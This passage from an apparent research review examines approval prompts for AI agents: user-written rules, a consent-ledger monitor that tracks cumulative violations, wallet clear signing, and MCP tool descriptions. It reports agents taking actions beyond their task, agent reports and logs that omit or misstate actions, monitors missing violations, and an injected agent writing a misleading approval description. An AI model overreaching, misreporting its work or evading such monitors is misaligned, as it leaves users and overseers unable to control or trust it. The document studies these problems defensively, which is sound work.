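The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time in such a short session. Most required actions went through in every design, so the higher blocking rates did not come from people refusing everything.

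The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants therefore approved about nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that ran when they were prompted.

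"Ask", apparently the careful middle option, was a reasonable rule for spending or sending because those categories mixed actions the task needed with actions it did not. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Participants could not know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

They also said yes more often than people in the other groups. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action.

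| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
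| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column overstates the difference because people who firmly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and not see the prompt, which left more willing people to answer it. But this can't explain the whole difference. Among all 35 participants with rules, including those who chose "never", the agent read the private messages in 19 cases, or 54%, compared with 35% among people who approved every action. Yan's data can't show why. One guess is that people who have just written rules assume that anything that still reaches them has passed some kind of check.

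### Clear descriptions of unrequested actions

"Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is a very clear prompt. It gives the action, the object and the price, and participants needed no technical knowledge to understand it. About a third of those who approved every action still bought the pass, although nobody had asked for one. A description of an action's effects does not tell users whether the action was part of the task. They have to remember their original request and compare the action with it, and people working through a list of prompts may not do so.

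More time per prompt did not obviously help people block overreach. Those who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. Those with automatic review spent about 12 seconds but blocked slightly less overreach. The comparison is loose because the prompts in the automatic review group were harder on average, since 7 of the 10 concerned overreach.

In the automatic review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so every block in this design was a person's decision. But it also referred three actions that the task required, and it returned only "allow" or "escalate", without a reason that a prompt could have passed on. Participants therefore couldn't infer from the referral alone that an action was outside the task. A line such as "You did not ask for this" would tell them directly, but Yan did not test one, and it would be only as reliable as the model's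 reading of the request.

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. Yan defines overreach as going beyond the assigned task, and treats what the participant wanted as a separate standard. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport, which takes little effort, does no harm and arguably helps. A traveler who is offered $12 insurance and decides to take it has given informed consent to something she had not thought of. An agent that could never propose anything beyond the literal request would be less useful.

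Before the simulated day, each participant had judged eight example actions, two per category, which allows a partial test of this reading. If writing rules had let people act more fully on their own wishes, their decisions should have matched these earlier answers better than decisions under automatic review did, but they did not. After Yan accounted for these answers, people with rules still approved overreach about 19.5 points more often than people with automatic review. Preferences may well explain many approvals in all three designs, but they do little to explain why people with rules approved more.

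The percentages are also hard to apply to real life because the study was a simulation. Participants spent imaginary money and exposed an invented person's messages, on a task someone else had set, and the study took about 11 minutes. They might refuse more often if their own bank account were involved, and they would know their own plans better than a script they had just read. But real users answer prompts for months, so fatigue has much longer to build up.

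The study's method also has weaknesses. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules design only, so 19 of the 35 people in that group were not randomly assigned. In the original random sample, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits did not produce the result. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan, the sole author, had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review, although participants gave consent and no real accounts were involved. The main finding should be replicated before anyone builds a product on it.

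Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, and their ratings of control and understanding did not differ reliably across the designs. The people who stopped the least overreach felt about as much in control as everyone else. A company survey asking users whether they felt in control would not have revealed the problem.

### Narrower rules

Yan recommends showing people what a rule will do before they choose it. Next to "ask", the screen could list a few actions that would trigger prompts and estimate how often prompts would appear. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could suggest a rule for that person and continue to ask about new recipients. Reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them.

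The suggestion about recipients limits the permission by person and doesn't address other kinds of message. That would not have been enough for Robb, because his buyers were all strangers and the problem was what the messages committed him to. A permission that matched his expectations might have read: "Muse may answer questions about this keyboard until it sells. It will ask you before it accepts a price, gives out your address or agrees a pickup time." This states what the permission covers, when it ends and which decisions stay with the seller.

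This wording is longer than "Allow Always", and the software would have to enforce it by recognising an acceptance or an address inside an ordinary chat message. The labelling software that Yan built for such rules classifies whole tools, not individual messages. Narrow rules can also fit later cases badly. Yan cites a test with simulated users in which an assistant turned one decision into a broader rule, which did not always suit the next case. For example, a seller who is happy for Muse to give his address to one buyer may not want it to give out his address at 11 p.m.

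## An approval screen built around consequences

A precise restriction can still be hard to apply. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user asks an agent to check suppliers' bills but allows it to send the auditor only the totals. The instruction specifies both the content and the recipient, so it is far more precise than the "Allow Always" permission Muse received. Later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, but the request doesn't show whether the file contains totals or raw invoice rows.

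The researchers designed an approval screen for this situation called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software behind the screen records what the agent does and works out the combined effect that the pending action and the earlier steps would have. The screen describes that effect in a short statement above the buttons. Unlike the design patterns from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the ledger comes with a user study.

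### Why the last step looks harmless

The agent copied the raw rows into `report.csv` several steps before asking to send it. The request to send the file looks acceptable on its own because the user has approved both the tool and the recipient.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a person can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, and highlighting the recipient is enough to expose it. Rewording "Send report.csv to the auditor" will not expose a cumulative violation, because the missing fact is not part of that step. A full log contains the fact, but the reader has to find the right entries and connect them.

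### From recorded events to a verdict

The ledger gets from the agent's activity to a verdict in four steps:

1. A recorder stores each tool call the agent issues, with its actual arguments, the files or accounts involved and the observed effects.
2. A tracker links files to their sources. It notes when the agent derives one file from another, copies a file or gives someone access to it.
3. An evaluator combines the pending action with this history into a projected effect. Here, that is the transfer to the auditor of a file that descends from raw invoice rows.
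4. The evaluator compares the projected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

The recorder never relies on the agent's own account, which tends to be incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's closing report referred to only about one action in eleven. Observed effects also matter because an agent's log can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

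The tracker in the second step follows a cautious rule. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

```
ancestry(new file)  ⊇  ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
```

The rule only ensures that every sensitive source stays in the record. It does not assume that the agent copied every input. Software engineers call this kind of record provenance, and the *PROV Primer* from W3C, the web's main standards body, introduces a general format for it.

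In the invoice case, the record must show what the agent did with the raw rows, not just that its output came from them, because a correct table of totals also comes from those rows. One event records that the agent selected raw rows. The evaluator checks the restriction "summary totals only" against both this derivation and the list of recipients.

The evaluator returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete to judge the action. Otherwise, it returns "violation" or "allowed". A system with only those two verdicts would have to either allow actions it could not assess or report violations without grounds. The verdict can also control a gate that stops a call from running. In the configuration Hossain and colleagues tested, the gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

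### Explanations that point to their evidence

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more accurate an explanation becomes when software builds it from recorded events. The explanations covered finished tasks, mostly searches for the answer to a question. The software splits the user's request into separate requirements. For each step the agent took, a model proposes entries on whether the agent treated a requirement as settled and whether the record supported that. Every positive entry must point to a specific event, and ordinary code discards entries with unsuitable pointers. Finally, a model turns the remaining entries into prose and is not allowed to add anything.

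For comparison, the researchers asked the same model to explain the agent's actions directly from the raw record. In a small sample of 26 records, human evaluation found 46% of these direct summaries unfaithful to the record, although 73% seemed to cover the essentials. None of the 32 explanations made using the checked entries were found unfaithful. The researchers also used a second model as a judge, but it was a poor substitute for a person. It rated 83% of a group of direct summaries favourably overall, compared with 22% in the human evaluation.

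A small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the summaries, and a stronger model might summarise a raw record better. Vineis and colleagues also point out that their method can explain only what the log recorded, and a stronger model would not change that. The ledger has the same limit, and it also has to predict an effect that has not happened yet.

### Four principles for the screen

A simplified sketch of the ledger for the invoice example, with partly invented wording, might look like this:

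```
You said:      Send the auditor summary totals only.

History:       E03  Selected raw invoice rows
               E04  Wrote them to report.csv

Next action:   Send report.csv to the auditor

Together:      This file was built from raw invoice rows.
               Sending it would give it to the auditor.

               [Inspect evidence]   [Allow]   [Deny]
```

Hossain and colleagues derive the layout from four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent word for word, so that people don't judge an action against a faded memory of what they asked for. The prompts in Yan's experiment left that comparison to the participants.

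The screen must also tie the user's review to the exact action. It takes the tool, file and recipient from the recorder, so the agent can't replace them with a flattering paraphrase. If the arguments change after the review, the software checks again, so approving one transfer doesn't authorise another.

Under the third principle, composing the consequence, the screen links events E03 and E04 to the pending transfer so the user doesn't have to. The combined statement describes the effect without calling it a violation. The user still has to compare this statement with the restriction at the top, but both are now on the same screen.

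Finally, the user must be able to check every claim. The statement links to the events behind it, and the screen shows where evidence is missing. Otherwise, the user would have to trust the summary as blindly as they once trusted the agent.

All four principles assume that the user stated a restriction. The owner of the shared photo folder asked for more storage and said nothing about other people's files. Even if the software had recorded who shares the folder, it would have had no restriction to compare with the deletion, so the verdict could have been "allowed". The ledger works well for checking whether an action breaks a stated restriction, but it is less suited to showing users what they should know before they decide.

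### What 80 people did with four screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, every participant decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps before the request.

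The first screen was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact arguments of the call, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full log in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the third screen but arranged them differently.

| | Ordinary prompt | With exact arguments | With restriction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
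| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from showing people more evidence. The third screen added the restriction and the history together, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. This matters because a reliable history requires a recorder and a tracker, whereas the restriction only repeats the user's instruction in one line.

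Organising the same facts into a ledger brought a smaller further drop, 7.9 points after statistical adjustment. Under the researchers' model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes zero. The ledger probably helped, but a study with 20 people per screen is too small to be sure. The gain in comprehension over the log, about 5 points, is equally uncertain.

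The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. The ledger's arrangement saved them some searching, but they still had most of the reading to do. They took about twice as long as people with the ordinary prompt and reported a much heavier workload.

Faster decisions may not be more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues too reorganised an agent's record, to help 12 people judge whether the agent had answered a question correctly. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With the ledger, participants' confidence matched their results somewhat better overall than with the log, which is encouraging, but an overall score can hide misplaced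 confidence in the cases people got wrong.

People using the ledger approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 for people using the log. They also approved 7 of 40 local violations, in which the request itself contained the forbidden element, even though the restriction was quoted at the top of the screen.

The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each. This is close to the ledger's overall rate, so such cases were not unusually hard for its users. With so few cases, the lack of an advantage over the log could be chance. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses too much when data passes through several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. A simple derivation could read, "This file came from a summary, which came from a spreadsheet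 that includes raw invoice rows."

### When the monitor misses something

Participants in the user study always saw correct statements. In a real product, software would have to produce them, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor, their name for the recorder, tracker and evaluator together, without participants. They used 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 matched harmless ones. These came from five scripted variants of each of 24 scenario pairs, so they amount to far fewer than 240 independent cases.

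The monitor identified 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), including 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

Further tests on the cumulative violations show which parts of the monitor do the work:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations found |
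|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| Without links between files | 48 of 80 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 of 80 |
| Without the accumulated history | 16 of 80 |
| Complete, but with partial records | 51 of 80 |

Removing the user's restriction also tripled false alerts, from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a weak substitute for knowing what this user ruled out.

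The last row is the most relevant to everyday agents, because an agent that works across a mailbox, a cloud drive and a supplier's website may leave only a partial record in each. With partial records, the monitor found 63.8% of the cumulative violations. Because the gate also blocked every "unknown", the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% when the records were complete. A trial run could fill in some missing effects before the agent asks for consent, but it would not recover unrecorded history.

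A missed violation is worse on this screen than on an ordinary prompt if people rely on the statement above the buttons. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the over-reliance they want to reduce. They call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice. Until someone runs that study, the 24.2% figure applies only to a ledger that is always right.

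The monitor's results also raise the question of why a person should decide at all. With the gate on, the two agents in the test carried out 6 and 7 unsafe actions in 120 runs each, down from 52 and 58, and nobody had to read anything. People shown a correct statement still approved about a quarter of the violations. Hossain and colleagues would leave the clear cases to the gate and send the unknown ones to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing. Another reason to keep asking users is that they change their minds. For example, the auditor may have phoned to request the raw rows, which only the user would know.

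### If unsafe requests are rare

Half the requests in the user study were unsafe. For most people's agents the share is presumably far lower, and this changes what the percentages mean. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people behave exactly as they did in the study:

| Per 1,000 requests | Ordinary prompt | Restriction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
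| Harmless requests refused, of 990 | about 83 | about 124 | about 140 |
| Reading time at the median rate | 4.5 hours | 10.7 hours | 9.2 hours |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests, but the user would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend more than twice as long reading. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the three unsafe requests would leak confidential data, but not if they would only create unwanted calendar entries.

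The 10 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of almost a million were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. This estimate roughly indicates how uncommon high-stakes actions are, but it is not a rate of unsafe requests, since most emails to customers are fine and some reversible actions are unsafe.

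The rates of approval and refusal would probably be different in everyday use too. People who see a violation in every second request learn to look for one, and volunteers in a 20-minute session have little else to think about. When targets are rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this for students who sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Approving an agent's action is a different task, but a similar shift would lead people to approve unsafe actions more often, and refuse harmless ones less often, than the table shows.

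Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that comes closer. During a coding session, the testers' software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, as habituation would predict. At the overall refusal rate, 8.6 of the 10 unsafe requests in the illustration would get through an ordinary prompt instead of 5.5. Anthropic published the study in support of its own automatic review, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

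Participants in the ledger study made at most 12 decisions each in the main task, so the study doesn't show how well the screen would work after 50. Showing the screen less often is one way to protect users' attention. If the monitor performed as it did in the benchmark, and users saw the ledger only after a "violation" or "unknown" verdict, the 1,000 requests would produce about 67 screens. About 9 of those, or one in seven, would be for unsafe requests, compared with one in a hundred if every request produced a screen. At the study's rates, users would approve about 2.3 unsafe requests and refuse only about 8 harmless ones. Another 0.6 unsafe requests would run without anyone seeing them, and that number would rise if the records were partial.

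## Crypto wallets: putting a signature request into words

Hossain and colleagues' monitor became less accurate when its record of the agent's work was partial. A cryptocurrency wallet has better information. The request it receives contains the exact call, and the program that will carry out the call is on a public network, where its code fixes much of what can happen. That should make a wallet request easier to explain accurately than a coding agent's actions. But wallet users have spent years approving strings of code they can't read, often with no way to reverse the result.

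### What the user signs

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of accounts that many computers keep in sync. A transaction is an instruction to change that record, for example by paying someone or running a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. The wallet holds a secret number called the private key and uses it to compute a signature for each transaction. The signature proves that the holder of the key authorised that exact instruction, but not that they understood it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) points out that a single uninformed signature can lose assets permanently, because transactions are irreversible.

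A token approval is permission for a contract to take tokens, such as units of a currency, out of the user's balance later. Suppose that a user holds 2,000 USDT, a token tied to the US dollar, and wants to exchange 100 of them on a website. The website's contract can't take her tokens without an approval, so her wallet receives this request (the address is invented):

```
095ea7b3
0000000000000000000000007a3e19c45bd2086f91ac4470e5d83b62c1f0a94d
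ffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffff
```

The first line selects the function `approve`. The second is the address of the contract that may spend the tokens, padded with zeros. The third is the spending limit, set here to the largest number the field can hold, 2²⁵⁶ − 1. USDT has six decimal places, so the limit is about 10⁷¹ USDT, which is effectively unlimited. If the website had requested a limit of 100 USDT, the last line would have ended in `5f5e100`.

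Signing doesn't move any USDT by itself, but it lets the contract take the 100 USDT for the exchange, the other 1,900, and any USDT she receives later, whenever its code allows. The approval lasts until she cancels it with another transaction, which won't bring back tokens the contract has already taken. Like Robb's "Allow Always", it is a standing permission that goes well beyond the task. A useful explanation would be: "This lets ExampleSwap take all the USDT in your wallet, now or later. Your exchange needs only 100."

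Users can also sign messages that have no immediate effect on the blockchain but can grant the same kind of permission when another party submits them later. The user pays no fee and sees nothing happen when signing, so the consequences are even easier to miss.

### A published template

Even a decoded request lacks facts that a reader needs. *Introduction to ERC-7730*, by Sourcify, a project that verifies contract source code, gives the example of the amount 1000000000000000000. To recognize this as "1 UNI", a reader must know which token it refers to and how many decimal places that token has.

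Clear signing supplies these facts in a template. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, define a file that matches each function of a contract with a short phrase and a list of labelled fields. For a payment, the phrase might be "Send {value} to {to}", and the wallet fills in the formatted amount and the recipient's name. Before using a template, the wallet must check that it applies to the contract in question. For the approval above, the published USDT template would produce something like this:

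```
Approve
Spender    0x7a3e...a94d
Amount     Unlimited USDT
```

This is far better than three lines of code, and "Unlimited" is the most important word. But "Approve" and "Spender" are still developers' terms. A user who thinks "Approve" means approving her exchange may not realise that she is granting a separate, lasting permission.

Castillo and colleagues expect an application's own developers to write its templates, since they know the contract best, but those developers may also want the contract to sound harmless. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker unrelated to the consent ledger, lists misleading or incomplete labels among the most common reasons reviewers reject a template. Sourcify warns that a template is not necessarily safe because it is in the public registry. Auditors and others can publish signed statements that a template faithfully represents its contract, and each wallet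 provider decides whose statements to trust. A few experts then do the check once per contract, so users don't have to attempt it at every signature.

A template can also become wrong after the review, because some owners can upgrade their contracts. *Add intent-tracking preconditions for upgrade and state-mutability detection* (PatrickAlphaC, 2026) proposed tying a template to the contract state it was written for. If that state had changed, the wallet would warn the user or show the request undecoded.

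Ledger started the format and handed stewardship to the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced the launch by a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Foundation, which wants clear signing to become the default on Ethereum. It is not yet the default, and in November 2026 the specification was still labelled "Draft", although version 2.1.0 was active and a third version was in preparation. Sourcify lists Ledger, Trezor and Ambire among the working implementations, and asks other wallet developers what is stopping them from adopting it. As adoption widens, wallets could begin to block requests that have no template, and the proposal *ERC-8283* warns that this could turn the registry into a whitelist of permitted contracts.

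### Simulation

A wallet can also simulate the transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain's current state, then list the balance changes, such as "−100 USDT, +99.8 DAI". Nobody has to describe the contract in advance, and the result is in terms users care about.

The list would show no token changes for the unlimited approval, though, so a wallet that relied on balances alone would make a dangerous request look harmless. *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which a transaction replaces the program that controls a wallet. Almost no tokens move, but whoever wrote the new program may now control everything in the wallet.

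Simulation can also raise false alarms. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* notes that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss, because the simulation shows the tokens leaving but not arriving. Ledger is promoting templates here, but the example is sound. A simulation can also become outdated, because other people's transactions can change prices and balances before the user's own transaction runs.

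### A summary from a language model

A language model can describe a contract that has no template and explain how the steps of a long transaction fit together. It can also invent a step or leave one out. Peng and colleagues built a system called MATEX to reduce such errors. It gives the model the decoded record of a transaction, with every call and token movement, and divides the work into four roles:

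1. A profiler interprets the familiar token movements and flags the uncertain ones.
2. An investigator looks up documentation for the uncertain ones only.
3. A synthesizer writes the explanation.
4. An auditor compares the draft with the raw record. It rejects drafts that mention amounts, tokens or functions the record doesn't support, or that omit fees.

When the auditor rejects a draft, MATEX removes the material that led to the error before trying again, because models tend to build on earlier mistakes left in their context. If the auditor also rejects the last permitted draft, MATEX returns it anyway. A wallet would then have to tell the user that the summary had failed its check.

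Peng and colleagues tested MATEX on 187 transactions that had already run, so a complete record of each existed. Before the user signs, no such record exists, and a wallet would have to simulate the transaction to produce one. Any errors in the simulation would carry over into the summary.

Three researchers in decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) reviewed the summaries. The table compares MATEX with the same model working in a single pass and with a single agent that had the same search tools.

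| Share that passed expert review | Single pass | Single agent | MATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete outcome | 71.2% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Clear and concise | 82.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Faithful account of token movements | 53.4% | 69.0% | 75.1% |

A summary failed on outcome if it misstated the final balances or omitted a material fee or a critical change such as an approval. Since 94% of MATEX's summaries were clear but only 76% were right about the outcome, at least 18% were clear but wrong or incomplete. Peng and colleagues found that MATEX sometimes left out minor fees and implicit approvals. The missing approvals should concern users, though the minor fees may not matter much to them.

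The auditor mostly improved the details. In a test scored by another language model, removing it cut the share of token movements described faithfully from 73.2% to 62.5%, but correct outcomes fell by only about one point. The checking also means a long wait for someone ready to sign. MATEX took 14 seconds on average for a simple transaction and 39 for a complex one.

### Signing with and without an explanation

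Qin and Duan's prototype is a middle ground between a template and a summary written by a model. It decodes the request, uses rules and known contract patterns to infer its purpose, and fills in a prewritten sentence. It also adds a green, yellow or red risk label.

Before testing it, they showed 30 people, most of them experienced, simulated requests on an ordinary wallet screen. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request. Participants rated their confidence in that decision at 3.8 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.0 for a harmless vote.

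The main study had 128 participants, all of whom had used a wallet. Half saw a copy of the standard screen from MetaMask, a popular wallet, and half saw the same screen with a plain summary, highlighted fields and the risk label added. Participants decided whether to sign each of six simulated requests.

| Request | Experts' risk rating | Signed on standard screen | Signed with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
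| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens to another blockchain | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited token approval | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the explanation, people signed more harmless requests and fewer dangerous ones, so it didn't simply make them wary of everything. Their overall accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 67.9% on the standard screen.

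However, this is weak evidence of comprehension. Qin and Duan scored decisions against the risk ratings while the new screen displayed a risk label, so a participant who ignored the summary and followed the label's colour would have scored well. Many may have done roughly that, since 48 of the 64 people with the new screen mentioned the risk cues in their written comments and 12 mentioned the summaries. The label may also explain why fewer people moved their tokens to another blockchain, which is an ordinary thing to want to do. Some participants complained that they couldn't tell what made a "medium" request risky.

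Participants' agreement that they understood the consequences of signing rose from 5.69 to 6.32 on a seven-point scale, but no question tested what they thought would happen. Their willingness to rely on the system in future rose from 5.18 to 5.93.

Qin and Duan's summaries reduced workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, mental demand fell from 67.8 to 42.6 and frustration from 61.2 to 38.7. The consent ledger increased workload, probably because the two studies used different comparisons. Hossain and colleagues' simplest prompt was already a short English description, so the ledger gave people more to read, whereas Qin and Duan's summaries saved people from having to decipher code.

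The exact figures may be unreliable. The signing percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people instead of 64, and the time the explanation added per task is given as about seven seconds in one place and one second in another. The general pattern probably holds because the differences in signing are large.

### Three questions about a transaction

Peng and colleagues did test comprehension, with 20 active users of decentralised finance. They showed each participant nine transactions, some as raw data, some with the single agent's notes and some with MATEX's explanation. After each one, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the transaction's main purpose, the action that took place in it and its main financial risk. They also rated how well they understood the transaction and how much they trusted the explanation, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

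| | Raw data | Single agent | MATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, simple transactions | 88.2% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Correct answers, medium | 64.7% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Correct answers, complex | 35.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% |
| Trust and clarity (1–5), simple | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Trust and clarity, medium | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Trust and clarity, complex | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

A simple transaction involved one service, and a complex one involved at least four or had nested steps. Explanations helped most where the raw data was hardest to follow. Even with the best explanation, these experienced users answered almost a quarter of the questions on complex transactions incorrectly. The percentages fit 17 participants rather than the stated 20, so the small sample may be even smaller.

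In a second test, the same people decided whether to sign five transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones. Ten people saw only the raw data, and ten also saw MATEX's explanations. The group with explanations refused 88% of the malicious transactions, compared with 36% for the other group, and wrongly refused 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 12%. They identified the actual threat in 72% of the malicious cases, so some of their correct refusals were made without fully understanding the threat. The attacks dated from 2021 to early 2025 and were well documented, so the model's training data may have included accounts of them, and a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

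### Tying the explanation to the action

In the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, signers approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed. Better wording can't help if an attacker controls the display. The explanation has to come from the data the wallet will sign, and the website requesting the signature must not be able to change that explanation. A hardware wallet can meet both conditions by decoding the request itself and showing the result on its own screen.

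Like a hacked website, an agent that has read a malicious instruction can put any description above the approval buttons. The consent ledger already ties a review to the exact call. Hardware wallets add a separation between the program that requests approval and the one that explains the request. An agent's harness could write the statement of effects from the tool call, without letting the model alter the statement, and then run only that call.

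This fixes the instruction but not always its result, since prices move and owners upgrade contracts. To handle price changes, exchange transactions commonly include a minimum. If the user would receive less than 99 DAI, for example, the whole exchange fails. The contract therefore enforces the statement "You will receive at least 99 DAI." An agent could make a similar promise about files: "This deletes these 38 files, and stops if the list has changed."

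### Whether more trust is a good sign

In both studies, trust rose along with better decisions or more correct answers, so on average the extra trust had some basis. With MATEX, the ratings also fell from 4.5 to 3.7 as the transactions grew harder and people made more mistakes. Because these figures average two ratings, we can't tell whether participants doubted the explanations or themselves.

Neither study measured what people do when the explanation is wrong. One of Qin and Duan's participants wrote that an error "would be worse than no explanation". That may be true for an error that hides an unlimited approval, but having no explanation is not safe either. People who saw only raw data rated their trust and understanding of complex transactions at 1.8 out of 5, and in the second test people with the same raw view still agreed to sign 64% of the malicious transactions.

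Researchers could test this directly by showing some people a summary that omits the unlimited approval and others the raw request, then comparing how many in each group sign. If more people signed after seeing the summary, the added trust would be harmful. A wallet could limit that harm by showing "Unlimited USDT", taken from the decoded request, next to a model's sentence about exchanging 100 USDT. A careful reader could then spot the mismatch, but someone who looks mainly at the label's colour might not.

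## Finding out what an action will do before asking

A crypto wallet can simulate a transaction because the contract's code and everyone's balances are public. An agent that is about to call a calendar service, run a script or press a button on a website usually has less information, and its approval prompt can't be more accurate than that information. The information may come from the supplier's description of the tool, a trial run, or a model's prediction of what will change.

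### What suppliers write about their tools

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool comes with a name, a list of the arguments it accepts and a plain-language description. The agent's model picks tools from this text alone because it can't see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that its supplier describes as a weather lookup. The code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An agent that asked "May I look up the weather in Lyon?" would repeat the supplier's description correctly but omit these other effects. The protocol has no built-in way to check the description against the code.

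Suppliers can also attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. These cover whether the tool changes anything, whether its changes destroy something or only add to it, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, an application should assume the worst on all four if the supplier leaves them out. This is a sensible default for deciding whether to ask the user, but it doesn't help the user answer, because a harmless tool without hints looks the same as a dangerous one.

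The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it. This is difficult for application developers, who often have only the supplier's untrusted text to rely on when informing users.

The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so a general deletion tool has the same hints whether the agent uses it on a temporary file or on a folder that four people share. The Model Context Protocol group working on these hints lists as an open question whether to add ones that can change from one call to the next. A draft proposal for preflight checks is also under discussion.

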